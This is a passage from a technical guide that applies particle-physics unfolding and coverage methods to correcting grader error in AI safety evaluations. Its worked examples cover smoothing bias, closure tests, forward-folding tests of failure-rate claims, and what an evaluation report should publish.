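If analysts simulate data from a spectrum of their own choosing, they can calculate the bias directly and tune the strength on the actual error. Brenner and colleagues did this in their comparison of seven unfolding methods, four of which have an adjustable strength: D'Agostini's iteration, a related iterative method, SVD unfolding and TUnfold. Their first test spectrum fell exponentially over 20 bins and contained 10,000 events. They estimated each method's variance V and bias b from 1,000 simulated datasets and minimized the average over the M bins,

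MSE = (1/M) · Σ (Vᵢ + bᵢ²).

They also tuned each method while requiring that its one-standard-error intervals contain the truth 68.3% of the time on average, to within one percentage point. When they minimized the error alone, the intervals of all four methods missed the truth too often. The added requirement largely fixed this, but it led to weaker smoothing and more noise.

Brenner and colleagues then changed the truth to a steeper exponential with 14,000 events but kept the matrix from the original simulation. All four methods still recovered the spectrum reasonably well, although the bias grew noticeably in a few bins. This is encouraging but a mild test for evaluators, because both spectra were smooth and the researchers treated K as almost perfectly known.

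Both the mean squared error and the coverage condition depend on the assumed truth, so a smoothing strength that suits one truth may be harmful for another. The table applies the curvature penalty to two possible models in the three-level example, with 500 responses and a known K. It lists the root-mean-square error of the severe share in percentage points, and the calculation allows negative estimates.

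| True shares: refusal, partial, severe | Error without smoothing | Error at τ = 0.03 | Best τ | Error at best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.05 | 3.1 |
| 90%, 2%, 8% | 3.3 | 8.3 | 0.0008 | 3.3 |

At τ = 0.03, the penalty moves the partial share halfway to one third, and half of that change comes out of the severe share. When 30% of responses are partial, the partial share is 3.3 points below one third and the severe share falls by only 0.8 points, a small error to accept for less noise. When 2% are partial, the gap is 31.3 points and the severe share falls by 7.8 points.

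An evaluator who tuned τ on models that often comply partially would therefore choose a value that hides the severe failures of a model that rarely complies partially. The best values of τ for the two models differ by a factor of almost 70. For the model with few partial responses, even the best value reduces the error by only about 0.02 points. A cautious evaluator might minimize the larger of the two errors by setting τ to about 0.004, which lowers the larger error from 3.9 points to 3.6. With this grader, smoothing helps little unless the evaluator already knows roughly what the answer looks like.

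### Closure and stress tests

In physics, a closure test is any test that unfolds simulated data and compares the result with the known truth. Schmitt explains that some are nearly worthless. If the analyst folds the simulated spectrum, adds no noise and unfolds it using the same simulation, almost every method returns the right answer.

An evaluator could make the same mistake by simulating grades from the previous model's shares and then using those shares as the reference or starting guess. The penalty would be zero at the correct answer, and D'Agostini's update would leave the starting guess unchanged. The test would therefore succeed at any smoothing strength, including one that would give an estimate of 1.7% severe failures for a new model whose true rate is 8%.

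Adding random noise and repeating the test many times makes it more useful, because the analyst can then check whether the calculated error bars match the actual scatter. A stress test changes the simulated truth while keeping K and the reference fixed, and Schmitt considers such tests the most interesting. *Unfolding algorithms and tests using RooUnfold* (2011) includes a severe example, in which the training spectrum has a single wide peak and the test spectrum has two peaks.

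Physicists have used closure tests to choose the number of iterations for published measurements. *A Practical Guide to Unbinned Unfolding* reviews eleven analyses that used OmniFold, all but one of them on real data. Most of the teams unfolded simulated data toward a known target and tracked how close the result came with more iterations. They typically used about five iterations for the final measurement, because the detectors' limited resolution made further iterations unhelpful.

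The exception, *Machine Learning-Assisted Unfolding for Neutrino Cross-section Measurements with the OmniFold Technique*, worked entirely with simulated data and describes its choice in more detail. The researchers calculated χ² between the unfolded result and the known truth after each iteration. They stopped once χ² had leveled off, after the 45 iterations mentioned earlier for OmniFold and 20 for a simpler alternative. However, χ² will level off too early if the known truth resembles the starting simulation more closely than the real data do.

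### A procedure for evaluations

The following procedure is an inference from physics and from the worked example, not from tests on safety grades.

1. **Find out whether smoothing is needed.** If the condition number of K is below Gras's threshold of about 10, the evaluator can invert K and skip the remaining steps. Volobouev (2023), in *Biases and Pitfalls in Unfolding*, likewise calls for regularization beyond the choice of bins only when K is ill-conditioned. A value slightly below 10 is less reassuring if it comes from few labels, since noise in K can lower it.

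2. **Fix the method and the rule before looking at the new model's grades.** This includes deciding which error matters. Volobouev points out that the cost of bias becomes clear only when somebody uses the unfolded result, and that physicists usually choose the strength without knowing that use. Evaluators often do know it. If a release decision depends on severe failures, they should tune on the error in the severe share, not on an average over all levels.

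3. **Simulate several truths, including an awkward one.** The list could contain the previous model's shares, a steady decline from harmless to severe, and a large group of refusals with a small severe group and almost nothing between. For each truth the evaluator draws as many responses as the real test will have, grades them at random according to K and corrects the result, perhaps 1,000 times. The strength to use is the one with the smallest error on the worst of these truths. If no strength clearly beats inversion, the evaluator should not smooth.

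4. **Repeat the selection rule inside every simulation if it depends on the data.** The L-curve, for instance, will choose a somewhat different τ each time. Volobouev notes that this adds uncertainty which the error bars from current software leave out.

5. **Correct the real grades at half and double the chosen strength as well, and publish all three results.** With noise-free grades and τ values of 0.015, 0.03 and 0.06, the model with 30% partial responses gets severe shares of 9.4%, 9.2% and 8.9%. The model with 2% partial responses gets 2.8%, 0.2% and, once negative values are ruled out, 0%. A spread that large relative to the estimate is a reason to fall back on the unsmoothed result. For iterative methods, doubling the number of steps is a much better check than adding one. In the example that starts from the previous model's shares, going from five steps to ten raises the severe share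 from 1.9% to 3.0%, a clear sign that the iteration has not finished.

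## Checking that intervals contain the true value as often as claimed

A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The share of intervals that actually contain it is called the coverage. The usual interval, the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors, has the right coverage if the estimates are centered on the true value. Smoothing reduces the spread of the estimates but shifts their center away from the true value. The standard error measures only the spread, so the interval gets shorter without accounting for the shift.

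Kuusela gives a formula for the damage. If an estimate has bias b and standard error s, then

coverage = Φ(b/s + 1.96) − Φ(b/s − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula assumes roughly normal noise and an estimate that is a linear function of the data, as in Tikhonov regularization when negative values are allowed. Only the size of the bias relative to the standard error matters. Coverage is 95% with no bias, 92% when the bias is half a standard error, 83% when it is one and 48% when it is two.

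The table shows the formula's results for the severe share in the three-level example, with 500 responses, a known K and the curvature penalty. The two models are from the previous section. One has a partial share of 2% and a severe share of 8%, and the other has a partial share of 30% and a severe share of 10%.

| τ | Interval, first model | Coverage, first model | Coverage, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
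| 0 | ± 6.5 points | 95% | 95% |
| 0.002 | ± 6.3 | 94% | 95% |
| 0.004 | ± 6.1 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.01 | ± 5.7 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.03 | ± 5.2 | 16% | 94% |

Setting τ to 0.03 shortens the first model's interval by a fifth, but about five in six intervals then miss the true severe share. Nearly all of those that miss lie entirely below it, so the evaluator would confidently report too few severe failures. The same setting does almost no harm for the second model, and the evaluator cannot tell from the interval which case applies.

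Collecting more responses lowers coverage further if τ stays the same. With 2,000 responses and τ at 0.01, the first model's standard error falls from 2.9 points to 1.5, but the bias is still 3.9 points, so coverage drops from 73% to 24%. A smoothing strength that was tolerable in a small test is therefore not safe to reuse in a larger one.

### Undercoverage in physics simulations

In *Shape-Constrained Uncertainty Quantification in Unfolding Steeply Falling Elementary Particle Spectra*, Kuusela and Stark (2015) measured coverage on a simulated spectrum of particle jets that falls steeply over 30 bins. They unfolded 1,000 datasets with SVD unfolding and with D'Agostini's iteration. Both methods pull their estimates toward a reference spectrum. Kuusela and Stark built that spectrum and K from a simulation that fell slightly faster than the truth.

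The first test measured how often the intervals for all 30 bins contained the true values at once, after each interval was widened so that this should happen 95% of the time. The intervals met that target with weak smoothing. With strong smoothing, which included the customary setting of four steps, they never all contained the true values.

Choosing the regularization strength by cross-validation improved coverage but did not bring it up to the claimed level. In the worst bin, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 32% of the time for SVD unfolding and 64% of the time for iterative unfolding. Coverage fell further when the simulation was less accurate.

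Kuusela and Panaretos tested two other kinds of interval on a spectrum with two peaks and about 10,000 events, again with 1,000 datasets. The Bayesian interval treats the smoothness penalty as a prior and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting probability. These intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time over most of the spectrum, but only 74.5% of the time near the taller peak, where the bias was large. For the bootstrap interval, the analyst simulates new datasets resembling the real one, unfolds each and reports the range of the results. These intervals contained the true value 82% of the time on average and 33% near the taller peak, because the range reflects how much the results vary but not their bias, which is much the same in all of them.

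Average coverage across all bins can look acceptable even when the intervals in the most important bin contain the true value less often than claimed. For an evaluator, that bin is likely to be the top of the severity scale, so coverage there needs a separate check.

Kuusela and Stark caution against assuming that published collider results are equally bad. Physicists typically unfold with two or more simulations and add the differences between the results to the error bars. This works if the simulations cover the range of plausible truths well and, in some sense, bracket the real one. But even when the simulations bracket the truth, the unfolded results may not. In the three-level example, the two starting points for D'Agostini's method, 33% and 1% severe, lie on either side of the true 8%, but after ten steps both estimates are too low (5.3% and 3.0%).

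### Smoothing less, or removing the bias

The simplest remedy is to smooth less than would minimize the estimate's error. Kuusela stresses that the best smoothing strength for an estimate is not the best for its interval, because the interval does not account for bias. The analyst starts from the strength that a standard rule selects and lowers it until coverage is close to 95%. Deciding how far to lower it is hard because the actual coverage depends on the unknown truth.

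Kuusela's 2016 thesis compared several choices at one point of a simulated spectrum:

| Choice of smoothing | Coverage | Average length of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest average error | 36% | 0.028 |
| Marginal likelihood | 48% | 0.030 |
| Undersmoothing, amount chosen from the data | 93% | 0.091 |
| Repeated bias correction | 93% | 0.079 |
| No smoothing | 95% | 40,316 |

Near-correct coverage required intervals about three times as long, which were still much shorter than intervals with no smoothing at all. In another of Kuusela's simulations, undersmoothing reduced the weight of TUnfold's penalty to about 1/45 of the value chosen by the L-curve, and the intervals became 3.6 times as long. When TUnfold also pulled the result toward a simulated spectrum, they became about ten times as long.

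The trade-off between coverage and interval length is much milder for evaluators with a short scale and a decent grader. In the three-level example, plain inversion, which uses no smoothing, gives an interval only 14% longer than smoothing at τ = 0.01. Undersmoothing to τ = 0.002 gives 94% coverage for the first model, but the interval is only 3% shorter than with plain inversion, so there is little reason to smooth at all.

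Kuusela and Panaretos propose repeated bias correction, which estimates the bias by simulation. The analyst treats the smoothed estimate as the truth, simulates datasets from it, unfolds them and measures how far the average result lies from the assumed truth. The analyst then subtracts this difference from the original estimate to get a less biased one, which serves as the assumed truth in the next round. Bootstrapping the whole procedure gives the final interval.

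On the two-peaked spectrum, five rounds raised the average coverage to 94.6% and the lowest to 91.7%. With 1,000 events instead of 10,000, the lowest coverage was 85% even after 15 rounds. Computing the intervals took 14 hours or more on a desktop computer.

For a linear estimate, simple algebra shows what the rounds do. If the penalty multiplies a pattern by the filter factor h, then after k rounds of correction the factor is

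1 − (1 − h)^(k+1).

After five rounds, a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.98, while a factor of 0.001 becomes only 0.006. The correction restores patterns that the penalty partly suppressed and leaves the noisiest ones suppressed. It therefore works well when a problem has both kinds of pattern, as a spectrum with dozens of bins usually does.

The three-level example has only one suppressed pattern, so bias correction only undoes the smoothing. With τ = 0.03, each round of correction halves the bias. Coverage for the first model rises from 16% to 73% after one round, 90% after two and 95% after five. After five rounds, the interval is almost as long as the one from plain inversion.

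Kuusela and Panaretos warn that the method can fail if the smoothness assumption is wrong. Sharp peaks or a steep fall over many orders of magnitude can create more bias than the correction can remove. A severity distribution with nearly everything in the lowest grade may have this problem.

### Bounds from constraints

Kuusela and Stark replace smoothing with constraints that they have physical reasons to believe. Their method, strict bounds, has four steps:

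1. Compute an interval for the expected count in each recorded bin, wide enough that all of them are right at once 95% of the time.
2. Find every true spectrum that, once folded, falls inside all of these intervals.
3. Discard the spectra that violate the constraints.
4. For each true bin, report the lowest and highest values among the spectra that remain.

If the true spectrum satisfies the constraints and the detector response is known, these bounds contain the true values in every bin at once at least 95% of the time. The analyst does not have to choose a smoothing strength.

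Kuusela and Stark tried three sets of constraints on the jet spectrum. The first required only that no count be negative, and its lower bound was zero in every bin. The second also required the spectrum to fall steadily, and the third added that it be convex, so that it falls more and more slowly. Each added constraint shortened the intervals greatly. The intervals were still longer than necessary, since they contained the entire spectrum in all 1,000 simulated datasets. Coverage was close to 95% only for true spectra at the edge of what the constraints allow, such as a flat spectrum.

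Part of the extra length comes from covering all bins at once. *Uncertainty quantification for wide-bin unfolding* (Stanley, Patil and Kuusela, 2021) describes shorter intervals that each cover a single quantity. Each interval is the range of that quantity among all allowed spectra whose χ² is at most 3.84 (1.96 squared) above that of the best-fitting allowed spectrum. These intervals had the right coverage in most of the paper's simulations, but the researchers could not prove that this holds in general.

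They therefore propose a second kind, prior-optimized intervals. Before seeing the data, the analyst takes the formulas that guarantee coverage and uses a rough guess at the spectrum to pick the one with the shortest expected interval. A bad guess makes the interval longer but does not affect the guarantee. Kuusela also describes a 2025 method from the same group that sets the χ² limit by simulation instead of at 3.84. In tests, its intervals kept the right coverage and were substantially shorter than the one-at-a-time bounds.

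### Which constraints suit severity grades

Physicists can justify assuming a falling spectrum because theory and earlier measurements lead them to expect one. Evaluators have no comparable theory for predicting how often a model will produce each level of harm.

Shares cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so it is always safe to impose those two constraints. In the three-level example, they narrow the interval for the severe share only slightly. With 500 responses whose grades match their expected shares exactly, plain inversion gives an interval of 1.5% to 14.5%, and the one-at-a-time method with nonnegative shares gives 1.5% to 13.7%.

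Requiring the shares to decrease from refusal to severe failure changes the interval much more, to 1.1% to 9.7%. But the first model violates this constraint because it fails severely more often than it partially complies. Over repeated tests, the interval would contain the true value of 8% about 80% of the time with 500 responses per test, but only a little over 40% of the time with 2,000.

The mistake would be hard to detect from the grades. With 2,000 noise-free responses, the best-fitting decreasing distribution has a χ² of about 2, which could easily arise by chance. For a model that either refuses or complies fully, an evaluator who believes that more severe responses must be steadily rarer would get a short interval that usually misses the true value.

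Convexity without a steady fall is easier to defend. With three levels, it requires only that at most a third of responses partially comply. With more levels, it allows the share of responses to rise again at the severe end, but not to peak in the middle. Because it allows this rise, it would probably shorten the interval less, and in the three-level example it would not shorten it at all. As with smoothness, the answer also depends on where the evaluator draws the lines between levels.

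### Unfolding in fine bins and then summing

Zech thinks the size of the errors on a smoothed result depends so heavily on the smoothness assumptions that the result can only show roughly what the truth looks like and rule out predictions that are far off. This is the reason for the earlier recommendation to also publish an unsmoothed result in wide bins.

Kuusela partly agrees, and asks whether explicit smoothing is a good idea at all, since all smoothing rests on assumptions that we cannot check against the data. Plain inversion is unbiased if K is correct, so its intervals have the right coverage. They may be very wide for single bins but quite narrow for sums of bins.

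Sums are easier to measure because inversion makes opposite errors in neighboring bins, and these largely cancel. In the three-level example, the standard error is 6.0 points for the partial share and 3.3 points for the severe share. The sum of the two shares has a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with the 6.9 points it would have if their errors were independent.

Unfolding directly into wide bins introduces the wide-bin bias described earlier. Stanley and colleagues simulated a two-peaked spectrum with 40 recorded bins and unfolded it directly into 10 wide ones. They computed K from a simulation whose peaks had slightly different positions and widths from the true ones. Over 1,000 datasets, the 95% intervals for seven of the ten bins contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

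They then unfolded the same data into 40 fine bins without smoothing and added these up in groups of four. Coverage returned to 95% in all ten wide bins, but the intervals were longer. A harsher test used a jagged simulated spectrum, built to fit the recorded data but differ from the true spectrum. With 40 fine bins, even the one-at-a-time bounds failed in one wide bin, but with 80 they worked again.

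Evaluators can apply the same order of operations to severity levels. In the earlier example, merging refusals with partial compliance before correcting gives an estimated severe share of 3.1% instead of 8%, and the nominal 95% interval of ± 5.5 points contains the true value only 59% of the time. Correcting all three levels first and then reporting the severe share gives an interval of ± 6.5 points that contains the true value 95% of the time. This interval is 18% longer, and the evaluator needs enough labels to estimate a separate column of K for each level.

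### A coverage check for evaluations

Before publishing an interval, an evaluator can measure its coverage by extending the simulations that the previous section proposed for choosing τ. Like that procedure, the extension is an inference from physics. It adds three steps to each simulated test:

1. Simulate a calibration set too, with as many labels in each level as the real one, and estimate K again from it.
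2. Correct the simulated grades with this new K and compute the interval.
3. Record whether the interval contains the assumed truth or lies entirely above or below it.

Simulating the calibration set matters because evaluators estimate K from few labels, while the physics studies mostly treated it as known or nearly known. Suppose the evaluator in the three-level example has 100 labeled responses in each level and inverts K without smoothing. Noise in K raises the standard error of the severe share from 3.3 points to about 6.8. An interval computed without this noise contains the true value only about 67% of the time, even though the estimate has almost no bias. With 1,000 labels in each level, coverage rises to about 91%. A check that reused the same K in every simulation would not detect this shortfall in coverage.

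The choice of true distribution for the simulation matters just as much. Simulating from the smoothed estimate, which is the evaluator's best guess, can overstate coverage. That estimate is already smooth, so smoothing it again introduces less bias. For the first model at τ = 0.03, a simulation from the expected estimate gives a coverage of 65%, but the real coverage is 16%.

The measured coverage is itself an estimate, since it comes from a finite number of repetitions. If the true coverage is 95%, 1,000 repetitions measure it to within about 1.4 points either way, which is enough to distinguish 95% from 90%. If coverage is too low for any plausible distribution, the evaluator should reduce the smoothing and repeat the check, removing smoothing entirely if necessary. If coverage is still too low without smoothing, the likely causes are noise in K that the interval leaves out or counts too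 small for the normal approximation.

An evaluation that reports many rates needs a stricter standard for each interval. If 20 independent intervals each have 95% coverage, all 20 contain their true values only 36% of the time. To be 95% sure that none misses its true value, the evaluator can raise each interval's level to 99.75%, which makes each interval about 54% wider.

Simulated grades follow K by construction, so this check cannot reveal a grader that behaves differently in the real test, but data with a known answer can. Kuusela and Panaretos unfolded real measurements of the Z boson, a particle whose mass distribution physicists know very precisely, and their intervals contained the known curve over the whole range. However, this was a single dataset, and they had used the same curve to estimate the detector's response. An evaluator can run a similar check on a batch of the tested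 model's responses that people have labeled in full. The evaluator uses part of the batch as the calibration set, corrects the grades of the rest, and compares the resulting interval with the labels, repeating this over many random splits. Because the splits share responses, 100 splits provide much less evidence than 100 independent tests.

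## Testing a claim on the raw grades

An evaluator sometimes needs to test a claim, such as a developer's statement that a model fails at most 1% of the time, more than to estimate the true rate. This doesn't require inverting K. The evaluator can use the grader's error rates to work out which grades to expect if the claim is true, then compare them with the observed grades. Physicists call this forward folding and often use it when they search for new particles.

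### The 1% claim

Take the pass/fail grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and suppose it flags 134 of 2,000 responses. If the model fails exactly 1% of the time, the most that the claim allows, the expected flagged rate is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585,

or 117 flags. The evaluator sees 17 more than that. If the grader's error rates are known exactly, only luck in the evaluation matters, and the standard deviation of the count is √(2,000 × 0.0585 × 0.9415), or 10.5 flags. The excess is therefore 1.6 standard deviations, just short of the 1.645 that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires.

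If the evaluator estimated the specificity from 400 labeled acceptable responses, the prediction of 117 is itself uncertain by about 22 flags. The combined standard deviation is then 24 flags, which reduces the excess to 0.7 standard deviations. Rejecting the claim would take 157 flags, rather than the 135 needed if the grader's error rates were known. The claim is false in this example because the true rate is 2%, but the calibration set is too small to show it.

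Failing to reject a claim is not evidence that it is true. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, therefore put the burden of proof on the developer. They start from the assumption that the failure rate is at least α, and certify the model only if the flagged rate falls below

α′ − 1.645·√[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ],

where α′ = Se·α + (1 − Sp)(1 − α) is the folded claim, n the number of graded responses, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of labeled failures and acceptable responses. The factor 1.645 limits the risk of certifying an unsafe model to about 5%.

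With α = 1% and 100 labeled failures, a model would pass only if the grader in the example flagged at most 77 of the 2,000 responses. A model that never fails would get about 100 false flags, so it would pass only about one time in six. Even if the error rates were known exactly, it would pass only about half the time.

Feng and colleagues tested their method with language-model graders on toxic comments, hate speech and responses from Alpaca-7B. The rate of wrong certifications stayed near the intended 5%, but the grader helped only when it was accurate enough. Their condition is that J² must exceed a threshold, which rises steeply as failures become rare. The grader in the example has a J² of 0.72. For a 25% limit and a model that fails 20% of the time, the threshold is 0.38, so the grader helps. For a 1% limit and a model that fails 0.5% of the time, the threshold is 9.8. No grader can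 reach that, since J² is at most 1, so testing the claim on the human labels alone would work better. Feng and colleagues also warn that their normal approximation may be poor for rare failures.

### Where folding and inverting agree

For pass/fail grades, folding the claim and inverting the grades use the same information. Subtracting the folded claim from the flagged rate and dividing by J gives exactly the difference between the corrected rate and the claim:

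(f − α′)/J = θ − α.

The correction divides both the difference from the claim and its standard error by J, so their ratio doesn't change. In the example, the corrected rate of 2% is 1 point above the claim, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the difference is again 0.7 standard deviations.

The two calculations can differ slightly if one estimates the noise from the claim and the other estimates it from the data. With known error rates, the standard deviation is 10.5 flags when computed from the claim and 11.2 when computed from the observed count, so the excess is 1.6 or 1.5 standard deviations. With 135 flags instead of 134, the claim would fail the 5% test by the first calculation and pass it by the second.

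### The bottom-line test

Physicists have found the same discrepancy in unfolded histograms. In *Should unfolded histograms be used to test hypotheses?*, Cousins, May and Sun (2016) argue that anyone who compares an unfolded histogram with a theory, even by eye, is testing a hypothesis. It is sounder to fold the theory and compare it with the recorded data, so they treat the conclusion from that comparison as the right answer. They propose a "bottom-line test" of unfolding methods, which checks whether the unfolded histogram and its stated errors lead to materially the same conclusion. A method's bias, variance and coverage do not directly show whether it passes this test.

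They tried the test on data simulated from two theories. One predicted an exponentially falling spectrum, and the other added a small bump at high values, containing about 2% of the events. Each dataset had about 1,000 events in 10 bins, and the detector blurred values by half a bin width. They unfolded the data in two ways, by plain inversion and by four iterations of D'Agostini's method.

Even plain inversion partly failed in a test of how well a single theory fitted the data. Inversion loses no information in principle, but the software estimated the noise from the observed counts instead of from the theory's prediction. The resulting χ² was identical to Neyman's χ², a less favored version of the statistic that follows the expected distribution less closely than the usual tests on recorded data do. An evaluator can avoid this problem by calculating the noise from the claim being tested.

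When Cousins and colleagues tested which of the two theories fitted better, the results from recorded and unfolded data differed only a little. Most of the difference also appeared with plain inversion, so stopping the iteration early added little. This is weak evidence that smoothing does little harm, because their software always started the iteration from the true spectrum of the simulation used to build K. They draw no general conclusion and leave the effect of smoothing bias to further work. *Unfolding by Folding* (2020) reports that its own resampling method and D'Agostini's generally passed a similar test, but it also calls for more studies.

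Zech found a clearer failure by estimating the width of a peak in 100 simulated experiments of 5,000 events each. The true width was 0.0800.

| Method | Average estimated width | Typical error of one experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Folding the model and fitting the recorded data | 0.0806 | 0.0052 |
| Unfolding into 8 wide bins, no smoothing | 0.0797 | 0.0077 |
| Unfolding with a smoothing penalty | 0.0848 | 0.0052 |

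The smoothed histogram overestimated the peak's width by almost one standard error, although its stated precision matched that of the direct fit. The wide bins gave a less precise estimate with no clear bias. All three methods located the peak's center accurately, so a smoothed result can pass the bottom-line test for one question and fail it for another.

Smoothing can also reverse the result of a test on severity grades. Suppose a developer claims that a model refuses 97% of the time, partially complies 2% of the time and fails severely 1% of the time, but the true shares are 90%, 2% and 8%. If the claim were correct, the three-level grader would on average grade 68.5% of responses as refusals, 20.6% as partial compliance and 10.9% as severe failures. With the true shares, the expected grades are 64.3%, 20.6% and 15.1%. If 500 responses receive exactly those grades, χ² is 9.4, which is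 above the 5% limit of 6.0. The evaluator therefore rejects the claim, mainly because there are more severe grades than it predicts.

Suppose the evaluator publishes only a distribution smoothed at τ = 0.03, which is 82.2%, 17.7% and 0.2%. This would mislead a reader into concluding that the developer was right about severe failures and badly wrong about partial compliance, when the reverse is true. Even the true distribution would seem to conflict with the published one, because its partial-compliance share is 2% instead of 17.7%.

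### The case for publishing unfolded results

Physicists who unfold generally do not dispute that folding is better for testing hypotheses. *Data Unfolding with Wiener-SVD Method* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2017) says so too, but it names other uses of a measurement, including the comparisons between detectors mentioned in the first section and ratios of results. Theorists can typically predict these ratios more precisely than the results themselves.

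Evaluators also need to compare results. Suppose a second laboratory tests the same model, which fails 2% of the time, with a grader that has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99. It would expect about 48 flags in 2,000 responses, compared with 134 at the first laboratory. Each laboratory can test the 1% claim on its own grades, but a reader who sees only the two counts would think the laboratories had tested very different models.

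The original team also cannot test every future claim, such as compliance with a 0.5% limit that a regulator sets later. Others can fold such claims themselves only if the team publishes what they need.

### Publishing the raw data with the response matrix

In *A response-matrix-centred approach to presenting cross-section measurements*, Koch (2019) proposes making the raw counts and the response matrix K the main result of a measurement. Physicists have long folded predictions with full simulations of their detectors, but usually only members of an experiment can run those simulations. If the matrix is published, outsiders can fold a prediction just by multiplying it by the matrix.

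The raw counts have no error bars in this scheme. An experiment that records 16 events has recorded exactly 16, and uncertainty enters only when someone uses the count to infer an expected value. The uncertainty about the detector goes into K. Koch publishes a set of plausible matrices instead of a single one, and averages the probability of the data over all of them:

L(λ) = (1/T) · Σₜ P(y | Kₜλ),

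where T is the number of matrices. An evaluator could produce such a set by drawing plausible values of the grader's error rates from the calibration counts. For a pass/fail grader, the calibration counts themselves are simpler to publish and contain the same information.

The matrix is useful for future claims only if it stays valid for them. Koch therefore divides the true events more finely than the recorded ones, so that K depends less on the theory used to build it. *Interaction-model dependence in calorimetric energy reconstruction methods due to non-linear material effects* (2026) reports that a matrix with a single true variable, built from one simulation of neutrino collisions, gave biased predictions when used to fold another simulation. Describing the response to each particle separately can solve the problem, but the paper notes that such results are harder to explain to theorists.

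Evaluators could do the equivalent by reporting the grader's errors separately for different kinds of acceptable response, such as plain refusals and harmless discussions of the topic. Anyone testing a later claim could then specify the mix of responses it assumes. However, each extra column of K needs its own labels.

Koch suggests also publishing an unfolded result if time and data allow. The extra work is probably modest, since both approaches need the same matrix.

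### Publishing the smoothing

A team that publishes a smoothed result can also publish a matrix that describes the smoothing. Tang and colleagues recommend this for their method, Wiener-SVD unfolding. Like other SVD methods, it splits the data into patterns and multiplies each one by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is

expected signal² / (expected signal² + expected noise²),

so a pattern survives if the physicist expects it to stand out from the noise. The method has no strength to tune, but it needs an expected spectrum. In one test, a badly chosen expectation removed its advantage over ordinary Tikhonov regularization.

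The smoothed result equals the plain inverted result multiplied by a matrix A. A theorist multiplies a prediction by the same matrix before comparing it with the smoothed result. The prediction then has the same smoothing bias as the smoothed result, so the bias cancels.

MicroBooNE, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, has made this a routine practice. *Measurement of charged-current muon neutrino-argon interactions without pions in the final state* (2025) instructs readers to multiply any prediction by A before they test it. *Measurements of the electron neutrino-argon differential cross section without pions* (2026) prints both the response matrix and the smoothing matrix for its measurements. The approach is not limited to the Wiener-SVD method. *Measurement of double-differential cross sections for mesonless charged-current muon neutrino interactions* (2024) uses two to five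 steps of D'Agostini's iteration and calculates

A = UK,

where U is the matrix that turns the recorded counts into the unfolded ones.

According to *Mathematical methods for neutrino cross-section extraction* (2024), comparing a smoothed prediction with the unfolded data gives exactly the same χ² as folding the prediction and comparing it with the recorded data. This holds in full only if the smoothing, A, doesn't completely remove any pattern, because a removed pattern can no longer count against a prediction. The comparison also needs the full covariance matrix of the unfolded result, not just an error bar for each bin.

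In the three-level example, smoothing at τ = 0.03 replaces the severe share with

−0.083 × refusal + 0.167 × partial + 0.917 × severe.

Applying the whole matrix to the developer's claim gives these numbers:

| | Refusal | Partial | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 97.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Claim after smoothing | 89.2% | 17.7% | −6.8% |
| Published smoothed result | 82.2% | 17.7% | 0.2% |

The negative share is the right number to compare with 0.2%, although it doesn't estimate anything real. The claimed and true severe shares again differ by 7 points, the partial shares agree, and χ² is again 9.4.

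In 2016 Zech called it "not very realistic" to publish the smoothing and apply it to every prediction. MicroBooNE's papers show that physicists can do it, but Zech also objected that results smoothed differently by two teams cannot be compared directly or combined, and that objection still stands. Volobouev considers the ability to combine independent measurements a basic requirement for any unfolding method. Raw counts are easy to combine, because an analyst can fold one claim through each laboratory's K and test it on all the data together. Readers can also easily overlook a smoothing matrix. For a short severity scale, publishing an unsmoothed result is simpler.

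### What an evaluation report should publish

The physics practices suggest a short list for safety evaluations. Only the point about prompts below rests on a test with language-model graders.

1. **The raw grade counts**, including the number of responses that the grader left ungraded. "134 flags in 2,000 responses" allows a reader to test any claim, while "6.7%" leaves out the size of the test.

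2. **The calibration table, as counts.** For each reference label, it should show how many responses received each grade, and the report should explain how the evaluator chose those responses. A specificity of 0.95 could come from 19 of 20 responses, 380 of 400 or 3,800 of 4,000. The excess over the 1% claim is then 0.2, 0.7 or 1.4 standard deviations. If the evaluator compared several graders and picked the best, the table should come from different labels, because Feng and colleagues warn that reusing the same ones inflates the rate of wrong certifications.

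3. **The grader's exact version and full prompt**, with any threshold that turns its output into a grade. Feng and colleagues compared two single prompts and a combination of prompts on the same toxic comments, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity changed with the prompt. A calibration table therefore describes one grader with one prompt.

4. **Any corrected figure, with its method and strength.** For a smoothed distribution, this includes the reference or starting guess, the rule that chose the strength, the covariance matrix and the smoothing matrix. The unsmoothed result belongs beside it, with negative values left in.

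Evaluators can publish all of this without releasing the harmful responses. For a pass/fail grader, the first two items are just six counts: the flags and passes in the evaluation, and the flags and passes for each class in the calibration set. A reader can use them to repeat the 1% test, try a stricter limit or calculate the corrected rate with a different method.

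## When the grader errs differently on the tested model

Every correction described so far takes error rates from one set of responses and applies them to another. The result is right only if the grader has the same error rates on both sets. If the rates differ, collecting more grades makes the answer more precise without bringing it closer to the truth. Physicists run the same risk because they build K from a simulation, which has to assume something about the spectrum they are trying to measure.

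### How a response matrix depends on the assumed spectrum

The wide-bin bias described earlier arises because each entry of K averages over everything in one true bin. If a bin holds several kinds of event, then

K_ij = Σₛ w_js · k_is,

where w_js is the share of kind s among the events in true bin j, and k_is is the probability that the detector records an event of that kind in bin i. The detector determines k, but the shares w come from the assumed spectrum.

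Events in the same bin can differ in position, for example. Volobouev points out that an event near the left edge is more likely to end up in the next bin to the left, so K depends on where in the bin the assumed spectrum puts most of its events. In the earlier test by Stanley and colleagues, where intervals failed in seven of ten wide bins, the assumed spectrum had peaks at −1.8 and 1.8 instead of −2 and 2, with widths of 0.8 and 1.2 instead of 1.

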